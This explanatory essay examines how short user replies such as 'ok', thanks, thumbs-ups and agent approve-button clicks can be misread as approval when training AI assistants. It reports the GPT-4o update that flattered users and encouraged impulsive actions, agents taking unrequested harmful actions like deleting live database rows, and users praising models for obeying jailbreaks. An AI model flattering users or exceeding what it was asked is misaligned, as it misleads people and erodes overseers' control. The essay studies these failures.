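In *On the role of context and prosody in the interpretation of ‘okay’*, Gravano, Benus and colleagues (2007) played 54 "okay"s from the games to 20 listeners to find out what people rely on. The listeners heard each word first alone, then with the other player's previous turn and the rest of the speaker's own turn. Each time, they chose between agreement, backchannel and the start of a topic.

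Without context, the listeners' kappa was 0.120, so they agreed only slightly more than by chance. With context, it rose to 0.293. Most of the improvement came from "okay"s that started a topic, for which kappa rose from 0.157 to 0.497, presumably because the listeners could hear the speaker carry on. For backchannels, it rose only from 0.118 to 0.164.

These values are lower than they would be for typical "okay"s, because the researchers deliberately included many that the original labellers had disagreed on. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since everyone heard the isolated words first. Still, the direction of the result is plausible and fits the programs' error rates.

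When the listeners heard only the word, their choices were related to its loudness, its length and how the speaker pronounced the vowels. Most of these relationships disappeared once they had context. They were then more likely to choose "backchannel" after a long turn by the other player, and "start of a topic" when the speaker said more after "okay". Final intonation, however, mattered with or without context. Listeners tended to hear a rising "okay" as a backchannel and a falling one as the start of a topic, but typed text doesn't include intonation.

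### How people respond to a machine

People may give feedback differently when they talk to a computer. In *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus*, Bell and Gustafson studied 33 people who asked a Swedish spoken dialogue system about flats for sale in Stockholm. The system had an animated face, and a person behind the scenes did part of its work. It never explicitly acknowledged what users said, but they gave it feedback in 18% of their 1,845 utterances.

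Bell and Gustafson classified each piece of feedback as positive or negative and as explicit or implicit. They also distinguished attention, which shows that the user received the message, from attitude, which shows what the user thinks. About 65% of the feedback was positive, but only about half of all feedback expressed an attitude. "Okay" appeared in all eight combinations of these labels. In one exchange, the system says it knows nothing about a nearby church, and the user replies "Well okay", then adds "yes but I think I'm happy with that". The researchers labelled this feedback negative, although a program counting positive words would find three.

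Even when users expressed a clear attitude, it was often about the flat rather than the answer. When the system said a building dated from 1890, one user replied, "Yeah, that sounds good". When it said another dated from 1997, the user said "Ouch!" and asked for something from the 19th century. Both answers may have been equally accurate and useful. If a developer used these replies as rewards, the system would learn to talk about old buildings. A user who said "Well that's not quite what I asked about", however, was judging the answer. A feedback reader therefore has to identify what the user is judging as well as whether the judgment is good or bad.

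The kind of feedback also depended on what the system had just done. When it failed to do what users asked, they tended to signal only that they had understood. If users of chat assistants do the same, some acknowledgments in a log will result from the assistant's failures. However, the study was small and its "attitude" category was broad. The category included replies such as "Yes, I would like to know if the apartment has a balcony", which answers the system's question without judging anything.

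Participants ranged from giving no feedback to giving it in 70% of their utterances. About a quarter gave it in at least half of their turns, and another quarter rarely or never did. Bell and Gustafson found no connection with computer experience and concluded that how often people gave feedback was partly a matter of personal style.

The system's design also affects how users give feedback. In this study the microphone was always on, and only 6% of the feedback came in a turn of its own. Most came at the start of a longer request. In an earlier system by the same group, users had to press a button to speak, and 89% of the feedback came in separate turns. A classifier trained on one interface could easily misjudge replies from another, such as an assistant's voice mode.

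### Clues that survive in typed chat

A typed "ok" has no intonation or loudness, but several of the other clues have equivalents in chat. One is the previous turn, which can be useful on its own. Gravano and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Core, who recognised agreement and understanding in transport-planning dialogues with 70% accuracy using only the label of the previous utterance. A feedback reader can do more because it has the full text of the assistant's message.

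Position is also easy to recover. An "ok" at the start of "ok, now add a second page" probably opens the next task, like the topic openings in the games. An "ok" on its own is harder to interpret. On the telephone, a word alone in a turn suggested a backchannel, but this is weaker evidence in chat, where a user with nothing to add will send a single word whether they are satisfied or not.

In typed replies, length and punctuation can convey some of what the voice conveys in speech. Agreements were longer and louder than backchannels on the telephone, so "OK!!" or "okay that works" may deserve a different label from "ok". This assumes that the pattern carries over to typing, which is a guess, and habits will differ. Jurafsky and colleagues noticed that some speakers seemed to keep one word for backchannels and another for agreements, while others used the same word and changed their intonation.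 In the Columbia games, adding the identity and sex of both speakers cut the best program's error rate from 14.3% to 13.3%. A developer could likewise compare each reply with the same user's other replies, since an exclamation mark isn't informative if the user ends every message with one.

Timing is harder to transfer from speech to chat. In speech, a long pause before "yeah" makes it sound less like agreement. In chat, the user may have spent the pause reading the answer, trying it out or doing something unrelated. Very fast replies are easier to interpret. A user who types "ok" three seconds after receiving a 600-word explanation can't have read it all, so the reply can't be an informed judgment of it.

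The user's next action may be the best replacement for the voice. A program that processes stored conversations can read on, as the more accurate programs did in the Columbia experiments, whereas a live assistant has to respond before it knows what comes next. Reading on doesn't help with closings, though, because nothing follows them, and Bell and Gustafson found feedback particularly frequent in the utterances that ended a session.

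### Using a language model to label the replies

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, written instructions for labelling English conversations, instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The conversations came from WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and MultiWOZ, a collection in which one person plays the assistant and another the customer.

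Their labels cover how people establish and repair mutual understanding, and fall into three groups:

- **Advancing:** acknowledging, following up, or simply taking the expected next turn
- **Disambiguating:** asking for or offering clarification, or giving more than the other person asked for
- **Addressing a failure:** correcting the other person, rewording a request, or restarting the conversation

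To test the model, three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each source. They reached an average kappa of 0.71 after discussing their disagreements and labelling again. The model had a macro F1 of 0.75 against their final labels. Macro F1 is the plain average of each label's F1 score, so the model may be considerably better or worse at recognising acknowledgments. The thirty conversations also contain few examples of the rarer acts.

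The acknowledgment label applies to both users and assistants. It includes "I see" and "O.K.", but also cases where an assistant repeats part of a request, as in "I can help you write a story". Shaikh and colleagues found that the chatbots produced too many such phrases, which gave a false impression of understanding. These phrases are longer and more formulaic than a user's "ok", so a model could classify them well but classify users' replies badly, and a developer would need to test it on users' replies separately.

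This scheme has no separate label for approval. Shaikh and colleagues count expressing an opinion as an ordinary next turn, so "That's exactly what I needed" would probably get the same label as an answer to a question. They treat a follow-up to a story, such as "Can you make it longer?", as a sign that the conversation is advancing, because the user evidently understood the story. But the user may also be mildly complaining that the story was too short.

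The labels for failures are more useful for judging quality. Corrections and reworded requests together made up about 23% of users' turns with the two chatbots and about 7% in MultiWOZ, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Failures also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, 12% of users' messages addressed a failure, but this rose to 30% when the user's previous message had also addressed one. Recent corrections are thus a reason to doubt that an ambiguous "ok" is approval.

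Some failures become visible only in the next conversation. Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of WildChat sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request the same user had made within the previous 30 minutes. Some of those users may well have ended the earlier session with "ok" or "thanks". To catch these failures, a developer has to link each user's sessions. Of the three collections, only WildChat had the user identifiers needed to do so.

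## Thumbs-ups, hearts and approve buttons

People use buttons such as a thumbs-up for several purposes, just as they do "ok", so counting only clicks doesn't avoid the ambiguity of typed replies. A thumbs-up is a common symbol of approval, and a program can record it without a classifier, but a click carries fewer clues to its meaning than a word. The user can't add an exclamation mark or continue with "that works", so the meaning depends almost entirely on where the button is and what the user has just seen.

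People who use AI assistants click on positive symbols in three main settings:

| Setting | What the user has to decide | What the click can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up button under an answer | Whether the answer was good | Approval of the answer, pleasure at its news, or encouragement |
| Thumbs-up or heart sent as a message or reaction | Nothing in particular | Acknowledgment, go-ahead, courtesy or approval |
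| "Approve" button in an AI agent | Whether the agent may do something | Go-ahead |

The rating button is the clearest of these three signals because the developer has asked for a verdict and knows which answer the user rated. An emoji in a chat is as ambiguous as a typed "ok", and its meaning depends just as much on the assistant's previous message. An approve button lets the user control the actions of an AI agent, which is an assistant that can do things such as run commands on a computer.

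### What people mean by a like

Most research on one-click reactions concerns social media, especially Facebook's Like button. Facebook introduced it as a way to tell friends you like what they share, but McDonald (2021), in *Please Like This Paper*, argues that people often use it for something else, as when they like a post about a bereavement without being pleased about it. An Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman had over 19 million likes by March 2021.

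McDonald compares a like to a nod or a "mhmm", which shows that someone is listening. Many people like their friends' posts out of obligation, often without really reading them. She argues that a like also helps the person who posted feel well regarded. A like can therefore be both an acknowledgment and a courtesy, even if the person clicking has no opinion of the post.

This is a philosophical argument, so it can't establish how often people use likes this way. Hayes, Carr and Wohn (2016), in *One Click, Many Meanings*, held focus groups with 25 people and interviewed 26 about why they used likes and similar buttons and how they interpreted those they received. They found both literal and ironic uses, and concluded that a like may reveal as much about the relationship between two people as about the content. They also thought likes do more than maintain social contact, so their account is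 less sweeping than McDonald's. Although interviews on this scale are useful for discovering what a click can mean, they can't reliably show how common each meaning is.

People may also misremember why they usually click. To reduce this problem, *What's in a Like?* (Levordashka, Utz and Ambros, 2021) asked people to look at posts they had recently liked on Facebook and give their motives for each one. It then related these motives to the post, the person's relationship with the poster and the person's own personality. A developer could similarly show an assistant's users a few of their recent thumbs-ups and ask what they meant by each.

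Some people evidently wanted a separate way to acknowledge a post. Participants in *A functional approach to the Facebook Like button* (2018) wished Facebook had other buttons, including "Agree", "Sympathy" and "Got It". The Conversation's *How Facebook changed what it means to like* gives the example of a friend who posts about feeling ill. Liking the post was the only one-click way to show you had seen it.

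Still, when Sumner, Hayes and colleagues surveyed 255 people aged 18 to 24 for *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes*, respondents regarded likes as more literal than not. They also saw Facebook's other reactions, such as "Love", as more deliberate and less automatic than likes. A heart that a user picks from a menu may therefore be better evidence of approval than a thumbs-up that takes one tap, though the survey was about Facebook, not AI assistants.

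Even if we knew what share of Facebook likes only show that someone saw a post, that figure wouldn't apply to a rating button. Friends can see who liked their posts and may feel ignored if nobody does. A rating under an assistant's answer goes to the developer, so the user has little social reason to click, and most users never do. People are more likely to carry their Facebook habits over to assistants in messaging apps, where they react to the assistant's messages with the same hearts they send to friends. This matters because Meta has used heart reactions in training.

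### A thumbs-up in court

Courts in Saskatchewan, Canada, had to decide whether one thumbs-up was an acknowledgment or an acceptance. In March 2021, a grain buyer, South West Terminal, wanted to buy flax from a farming company, Achter Land & Cattle. According to Mondaq's *Use of a thumbs up emoji creates a valid and binding contract*, the offer was for 86 tonnes at $17 a bushel, with delivery in November. The buyer's agent texted Chris Achter a photo of the contract's first page with the words "please confirm flax contract", and Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji.

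The farming company later said it had no obligation to deliver the flax, and the buyer sued. Achter said the emoji confirmed only that he had received the contract, while the buyer said it meant he had accepted the contract.

In June 2023, a judge of the Court of King's Bench ruled for the buyer and awarded it $82,200.21. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's case summary, *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), the two companies had been making contracts by text message since 2020. Achter had approved earlier contracts with "yup", "okay" or "looks good", and the procedure this time was nearly identical.

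Achter argued that this sale differed from the earlier ones in an important way. Canadian Lawyer's *Thumbs up emoji constituted acceptance of contract, Saskatchewan court rules* reports him as saying that most of the earlier sales involved grain he had already harvested. When a crop still had to grow, he said, he insisted on a clause protecting him if hail or drought destroyed it, and he had expected one here.

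The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling by two to one in December 2024. Goldman, in *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, quotes the majority as saying that the first judge would have been wrong to assume that a thumbs-up always means "I agree". The test was how an objective observer would have understood this one. Achter, the farming company, argued that no other emoji would have been more suitable for acknowledging receipt. The majority replied that Achter didn't have to use an emoji at all, and had used words before.

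All three appeal judges found that the companies had agreed on the contract. The dissenting judge objected only to counting the emoji as the signature that Saskatchewan's Sale of Goods Act required. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in July 2025, so the ruling stands.

The judges relied on the message just before the emoji, which asked for confirmation, and on the sender's earlier replies in similar situations. A feedback reader can use the same clues. Goldman thinks the court might have been less confident if the companies had never dealt with each other. Many users of an assistant have no history with it, and those who do may not use a thumbs-up consistently.

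Courts and developers also interpret messages for different purposes. A court can hold someone to what their message would reasonably convey, even if they privately meant something else. But if a user sends a thumbs-up only to show that they have read an answer, labelling it as approval will train the model on an error, even if the label seemed reasonable.

Neither side's interpretation would have made the emoji a rating. The buyer argued that Achter had agreed to sell flax, which nobody had delivered yet. His earlier "looks good" had also served to accept a contract, although it sounds like a verdict. A feedback reader limited to the labels "positive" and "neutral" would probably have marked all these replies positive, although none of them rated anyone's work.

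### Rewards meant as instructions

People use buttons for their own purposes even when the instructions are explicit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down or use objects. At any time, participants could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and told participants they couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

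Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with either object at that point, so the researchers concluded that people were trying to get her to use it next. In interviews, many participants said they had used object rewards this way or had tried to.

Sophie's learning algorithm had no way to recognise this. It ignored which object the participant had clicked on and treated every reward as a comment on the current situation or the last action. Sophie used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action $a$ is in each situation $s$. After each action, it updates the estimate:

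$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.3\,\big[r + 0.75 \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new situation. Suppose all the estimates are still 0, Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf, and a participant gives the bowl a reward of 1 because they want her to pick it up. The estimate for putting the flour back rises from 0 to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0. Sophie has learned to repeat what she just did, which may be the opposite of what the participant wanted.

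The rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her. Alternatively, they may have stopped sending negative rewards because she didn't visibly react to them. Some participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. If users of a chat assistant reason the same way, some thumbs-ups are meant as encouragement after an answer that wasn't good.

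Changing the interface can help. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to use guidance, and a second user study found that Sophie learned significantly better on several measures. They later found that people used the reward channel less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it. The system in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* has four buttons, two for judging what a robot has done and two for judging what it appears to intend. A chat assistant could offer separate "Got it" and "Good answer" buttons, though users would have to learn the difference and care enough to choose.

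### Permission to act

Agents collect far more approvals than ratings because they ask for permission many times during one task. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

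Users click approve before there is a result to judge, so a 97% approval rate measures how often they let the agent proceed, not how satisfied they were. They may let it run a program's tests because the command is harmless, because they want to see what happens, or because the agent can't continue otherwise.

Most users probably don't read every prompt carefully either. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

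These figures give a rough idea of how little a click reveals, even about safety. If users approve about 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, then

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{dangerous})} \approx \frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12$$

If 99% of commands are safe, an approval raises the probability that a command is safe only to about 99.1%. A refusal is more informative, since it raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 4%. The calculation combines data from real users and from paid testers, who had none of their own work at risk and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

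Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. They can read and judge a plan before the agent acts on it, so approval partly reflects their judgment of the plan, but not of the program the agent later writes. Developers who want to learn from approvals should record what was on the screen, because the same button can authorise a command or accept a piece of writing.

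Some approved actions also turn out badly. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions aren't typical, but a developer who rewarded every approval in them would probably reward some harmful actions.

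### When sincere approval rewards flattery

Separating approval from acknowledgment doesn't guarantee a good training signal, because people can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

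In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed the ratings along with other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

A simplified example shows how this can happen without a single misread click. Suppose the total reward combines a main score with a score learned from thumbs ratings:

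$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

A user asks whether to quit their job to sell a weak product. An honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, because some users dislike hearing it. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weight on the thumbs score, $w$, is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If $w$ is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen even when every thumbs-up is real approval, so telling approval from acknowledgment perfectly would not prevent it.

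Testing on users didn't reveal the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. Since the test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, it was likely to favour the same flattery.

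OpenAI first said, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users click soon after reading an answer, when they know whether they liked it but often don't know whether the advice was good. OpenAI later said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

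OpenAI said thumbs ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's reason doesn't address his concern, which is about the thumbs-up.

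## How training pipelines label user replies

Several research groups have published the categories and prompts they use to turn users' replies into training labels. Almost all count "thank you" as approval. They rarely mention a bare "ok" or a "yes" to an offer, so readers usually have to infer from the definitions how these are labeled.

### Thanks and praise in one category

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided the feedback in chat logs into five categories, which other researchers have since reused. Four are negative: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and says how to fix it, points out an error without saying how to fix it, or asks for something the answer should have included. The fifth is positive feedback, which they define as "The user confirms that the model did a good job, possibly thanking it".

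Under this definition, thanking the assistant counts as approval of its work, so Kongsilp's user who says "Thank you so much for trying!" before giving up would probably get a positive label. A bare "ok" or a "yes" to "Shall I continue?" contains neither thanks nor praise, so both would presumably count as no feedback. Some go-aheads could still be labeled positive, because the paper lists "that's correct" among the phrases that signal praise, and users also say this to confirm that the assistant has understood a request.

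The researchers wanted categories that people and models could read directly from the text. To save time, they suggested that annotators first read only the user's messages, then read the whole conversation if a message looked like feedback. An annotator who worked this way would check the context of a "thank you" but probably pass over an "ok".

One of the researchers labelled the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Excluding non-English and offensive conversations left 223, containing 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them positive. Mixtral, an open language model, then searched the same conversations for feedback. Of the 134 passages it returned, 58 matched the human labels, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. It never confused praise with a complaint, but nine positive examples are too few to show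 how often it would mistake an ordinary message for praise.

They also tried two changes to the prompt. When they removed the categories and asked for any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. When they asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 to more than 96% of its findings, so the ratings were useless for deciding when to abstain. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check.

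Running the original prompt on the full collection produced about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for each positive one. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the answers that had received positive feedback. For one model, Mistral 7B, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version to the original in 78% of comparisons. However, the original had no chat training, and a version trained on the same number of random conversations was preferred to it in 75%. With two other models as judges, the version trained on positive feedback led the one trained on random conversations by four and six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on conversations of any kind, and the positive labels added a little.

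### When the praise is real but unhelpful

Liu and colleagues used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. This makes detecting feedback harder, because the test includes all the ordinary messages that contain none. With their new prompt, which included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted 55% of the messages into positive, negative and no feedback, compared with 30% with the 2024 prompt.

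The new prompt did worse on positive feedback, though. Only 26% of the messages it labeled positive were positive, compared with 70% for the old prompt. The test contained few positive messages, so these figures are rough. Still, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the new prompt, even though its positive labels were less reliable.

Positive labels caused problems even when they were correct. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that had led to positive feedback with 1,000 random ones in each of two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The first group was slightly more toxic. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Many of these users were jailbreaking the model, or getting it to ignore its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it to continue.

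The usefulness of praise may depend on who gives it. Requests that led to praise scored lowest on a measure of prompt quality in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing models, but highest in WildChat, where people had everyday tasks.

The researchers then trained models with KTO, a method that makes responses with positive labels more likely and responses with negative labels less likely. Mistral 7B, trained on WildChat feedback, rose from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. Vicuna 7B, trained on LMSYS feedback, stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. Misread praise may not explain Vicuna's results, since most of the feedback was negative and came from conversations with older models. When the researchers ignored the feedback and trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, both models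 improved on both tests.

### Acknowledgment as a sign of satisfaction

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nine signs of satisfaction in user replies: gratitude, learning, compliance, praise, personal details, humour, acknowledgment, positive closure and "getting there". Its standard example of a satisfied reply is "thank you". Judging by the names, a bare "ok" would count as acknowledgment, but that category may be narrower, since the paper also uses the phrase "acknowledgment of progress". A "yes" to an offer might count as compliance if that includes going along with a suggestion.

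If these readings are right, a closing "ok, thanks" could match acknowledgment, gratitude and positive closure at once. A user who wrote it after giving up on the spreadsheet formula would look more satisfied than one who wrote only "perfect".

The list is slightly modified from one in SPUR, a method that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. SPUR prompts GPT-4 to identify what satisfied and dissatisfied users tend to say, based on conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It then uses these lists to score other conversations. Acknowledgment is therefore probably on the list because it appeared in conversations with a thumbs-up.

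Such a pattern can be real and still be a poor basis for a label. Suppose 30% of conversations with a thumbs-up contain an acknowledgment, and 20% of those with a thumbs-down do. If the two groups are the same size, 40% of the conversations with an acknowledgment got a thumbs-down. The pattern also comes only from users who rate conversations, and they may acknowledge things more often than other users.

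Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their lists to about 149,000 WildChat conversations. Of 628,467 messages, it marked 8,186 (1.3%) as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied. With so few marked satisfied, either GPT-4o applied the acknowledgment category sparingly or few users typed bare acknowledgments. Its agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. This agreement shows only that GPT-4o and the experts applied the lists in similar ways. If the lists treat acknowledgment as satisfaction, GPT-4o and the experts can agree perfectly and both be wrong about whether the user was satisfied.

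Shi and colleagues build their training data in a way that limits the harm from a misread "ok". They train on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A model always writes the better answer, using a summary of what the user seemed to want. In one version of the data, the worse answer is the one the user complained about. A misread "ok" can add a false preference to the summary, but it can't turn the answer the user received into an example to imitate.

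### Scales with no room for "unclear"

Other researchers use SPUR's score directly to measure satisfaction, and an acknowledgment could have a larger effect on their results. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get a number from −100 to 100. If "ok" matches a satisfaction pattern and nothing matches a dissatisfaction pattern, the result is above zero.

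*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compares SPUR, which predicts only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", with methods that also have a neutral label. To do this, it treats every SPUR score between $-k$ and $k$ as neutral. A developer could do the same, and the choice of $k$ would then determine whether a conversation with one acknowledgment counts as approval.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a SPUR-style prompt that requires the model to list the matching patterns and then choose "SAT" or "DSAT", even if no pattern matches. The model also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, so a developer could discard the low-confidence cases if the scores are more informative than Mixtral's were.

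Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) also use two classes in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*. A refinement is an attempt to fix the previous answer and counts as negative. A follow-up is "a positive signal indicating that the user's goal was met". A "yes" to "Shall I continue?" isn't an attempt to fix anything, so it would presumably count as a follow-up, even though the user is still waiting for the rest of the answer.

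*BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating assistants, uses a scale whose middle level, 3, is for users who express no view. Level 4 is for users who show by their behaviour that they accept the answer, for instance by asking a deeper question or moving on to a similar task. "Thank you very much" is an example of level 5, the top level. A bare "ok" would probably get a 3, but "ok, now the next one" might get a 4, even if the next task doesn't build on the first result.

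### How neutral replies acquire labels

Before building WildReward, Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from how they defined feedback. Peng and colleagues asked for strong, explicit evidence, while Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing details.

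Because explicit praise was so rare, Peng and colleagues looked for other signs of approval. They checked 200 of the classified messages by hand and found that 14% of the neutral ones were relevant follow-up questions. They took these questions as a sign of active involvement and added the "positive engagement" level for them. However, they set a stricter standard in their prompt, where they warn that "Users often ask follow-up questions even when they are dissatisfied" and require positive emotion, as in "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"

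The same prompt gives "Okay, next question." as an example of a neutral reply, so a bare "ok" or a "yes" to an offer should be neutral too. But the prompt also lets the feedback reader, a language model, change the label to positive engagement if the assistant's answer is excellent, or to explicit rejection if it is poor. The training data can therefore record a user who wrote "Okay, next question." as having rejected the answer, when it was the model that rated the answer poor. The label may be right about the answer's quality, but it isn't evidence of what the user thought.

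Neutral replies can also be relabeled as positive because they resemble positive ones. Peng and colleagues do this when a neutral reply is within two turns of a positive one and a program that compares the meaning of sentences rates their similarity above 0.6. Suppose a user writes "Perfect, now translate chapter two" and then "now translate chapter three". The second message contains no judgment, but it resembles the first and comes directly after it, so it could be relabeled. An "ok" near an "ok, thanks" could presumably also qualify.

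This step added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. To justify it, the researchers checked 20 random cases, 90% of which supported the idea. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Adding the labels raised the reward model's accuracy by two percentage points on both chat and mathematics in RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers.

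Most of WildReward's positive labels probably rest on something weaker than explicit praise. If 12,310 labels were a 29% increase, the number of positive labels rose from about 42,000 to about 55,000, which is 29% of the 186,000 labels in the final data. By comparison, only about 6% of the non-neutral replies in the first sample were positive.

The prompt's highest level applies when the "User expresses gratitude, satisfaction, or says the problem is solved". Gratitude alone is enough, so a "thank you" after a failed repair could receive the top score.

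Peng and colleagues cleaned the data by removing queries of fewer than five words, which makes all these placements less certain. If they applied this rule to users' follow-ups as well as their requests, most bare "ok"s and "thank you"s never reached the feedback reader. However, the prompt's examples include "Perfect answer.", which suggests that short follow-ups did get through.

The table compares the schemes. "Inferred" means that the placement follows from the definitions and not from a matching example.

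| Scheme | "ok" | "yes" to an offer | "thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues | No feedback (inferred) | No feedback (inferred) | Positive |
| Shi and colleagues | Satisfied, as acknowledgment (inferred) | Unclear, possibly satisfied (inferred) | Satisfied |
| Chugh and colleagues | Positive, if it gets a label (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive, if it gets a label (inferred) |
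| *BoRP* | 3 out of 5 (inferred) | 3 or 4 out of 5 (inferred) | 5 out of 5 if emphatic |
| Peng and colleagues | Neutral, but can change (inferred) | Neutral, but can change (inferred) | Explicit satisfaction |

### The effect of 572 labels

Peng and colleagues also found errors in the negative labels. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b check whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful, which corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final data.

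The smaller version of WildReward, with 4 billion parameters, was then trained without this check. RM-Bench has one set of harmful requests, where the better answer is a refusal, and one of harmless requests, where it is a helpful reply.

| Training data | Harmful requests: prefers the refusal | Harmless requests: prefers the helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
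| Without the similarity step | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the reward model without the check had learned to rate harmful answers above refusals. It also did better on harmless requests than the version with the check, because it rated refusals low whatever the request. The check corrected this bias but introduced a smaller one towards refusing harmless requests.

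These few labels probably had such a large effect because they were all on refusals and were all wrong in the same direction. Refusals are rare in chat logs, so there was little other data to outweigh the wrong labels. Misread go-aheads could have a similar effect because they also follow one kind of response, but nobody has tested this.

WildReward's labels evidently contain a good deal of information about quality, though most of it may come from complaints. The larger version of WildReward, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 69.7% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, more than any of the eight conventional reward models in the test, some of which had 70 billion parameters. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than most of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward raised its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, while training it with a reward model built from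 conventional preference data raised the average to 60.4.

### Learning from what the reply says

A user who complains that a reply is "too formal" also indicates what to change, but a positive or negative label discards that information. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep it by comparing the probability of the assistant's words with and without the user's follow-up. They add the follow-up to the original request as "a future user message" and tell the model, "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt".

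The researchers didn't test a bare "ok". Their closest examples were follow-ups unrelated to the answer, such as a request for 27 times 4 after the model had drafted an email. The signal was close to zero for nearly every word and sometimes slightly positive, especially for words the model had predicted with low confidence, so a change of subject seemed to count as neutral or mildly positive feedback. An "ok" might have a similar effect, but it is more closely connected to the answer than an unrelated question is, and these observations come from a small set of illustrative examples.

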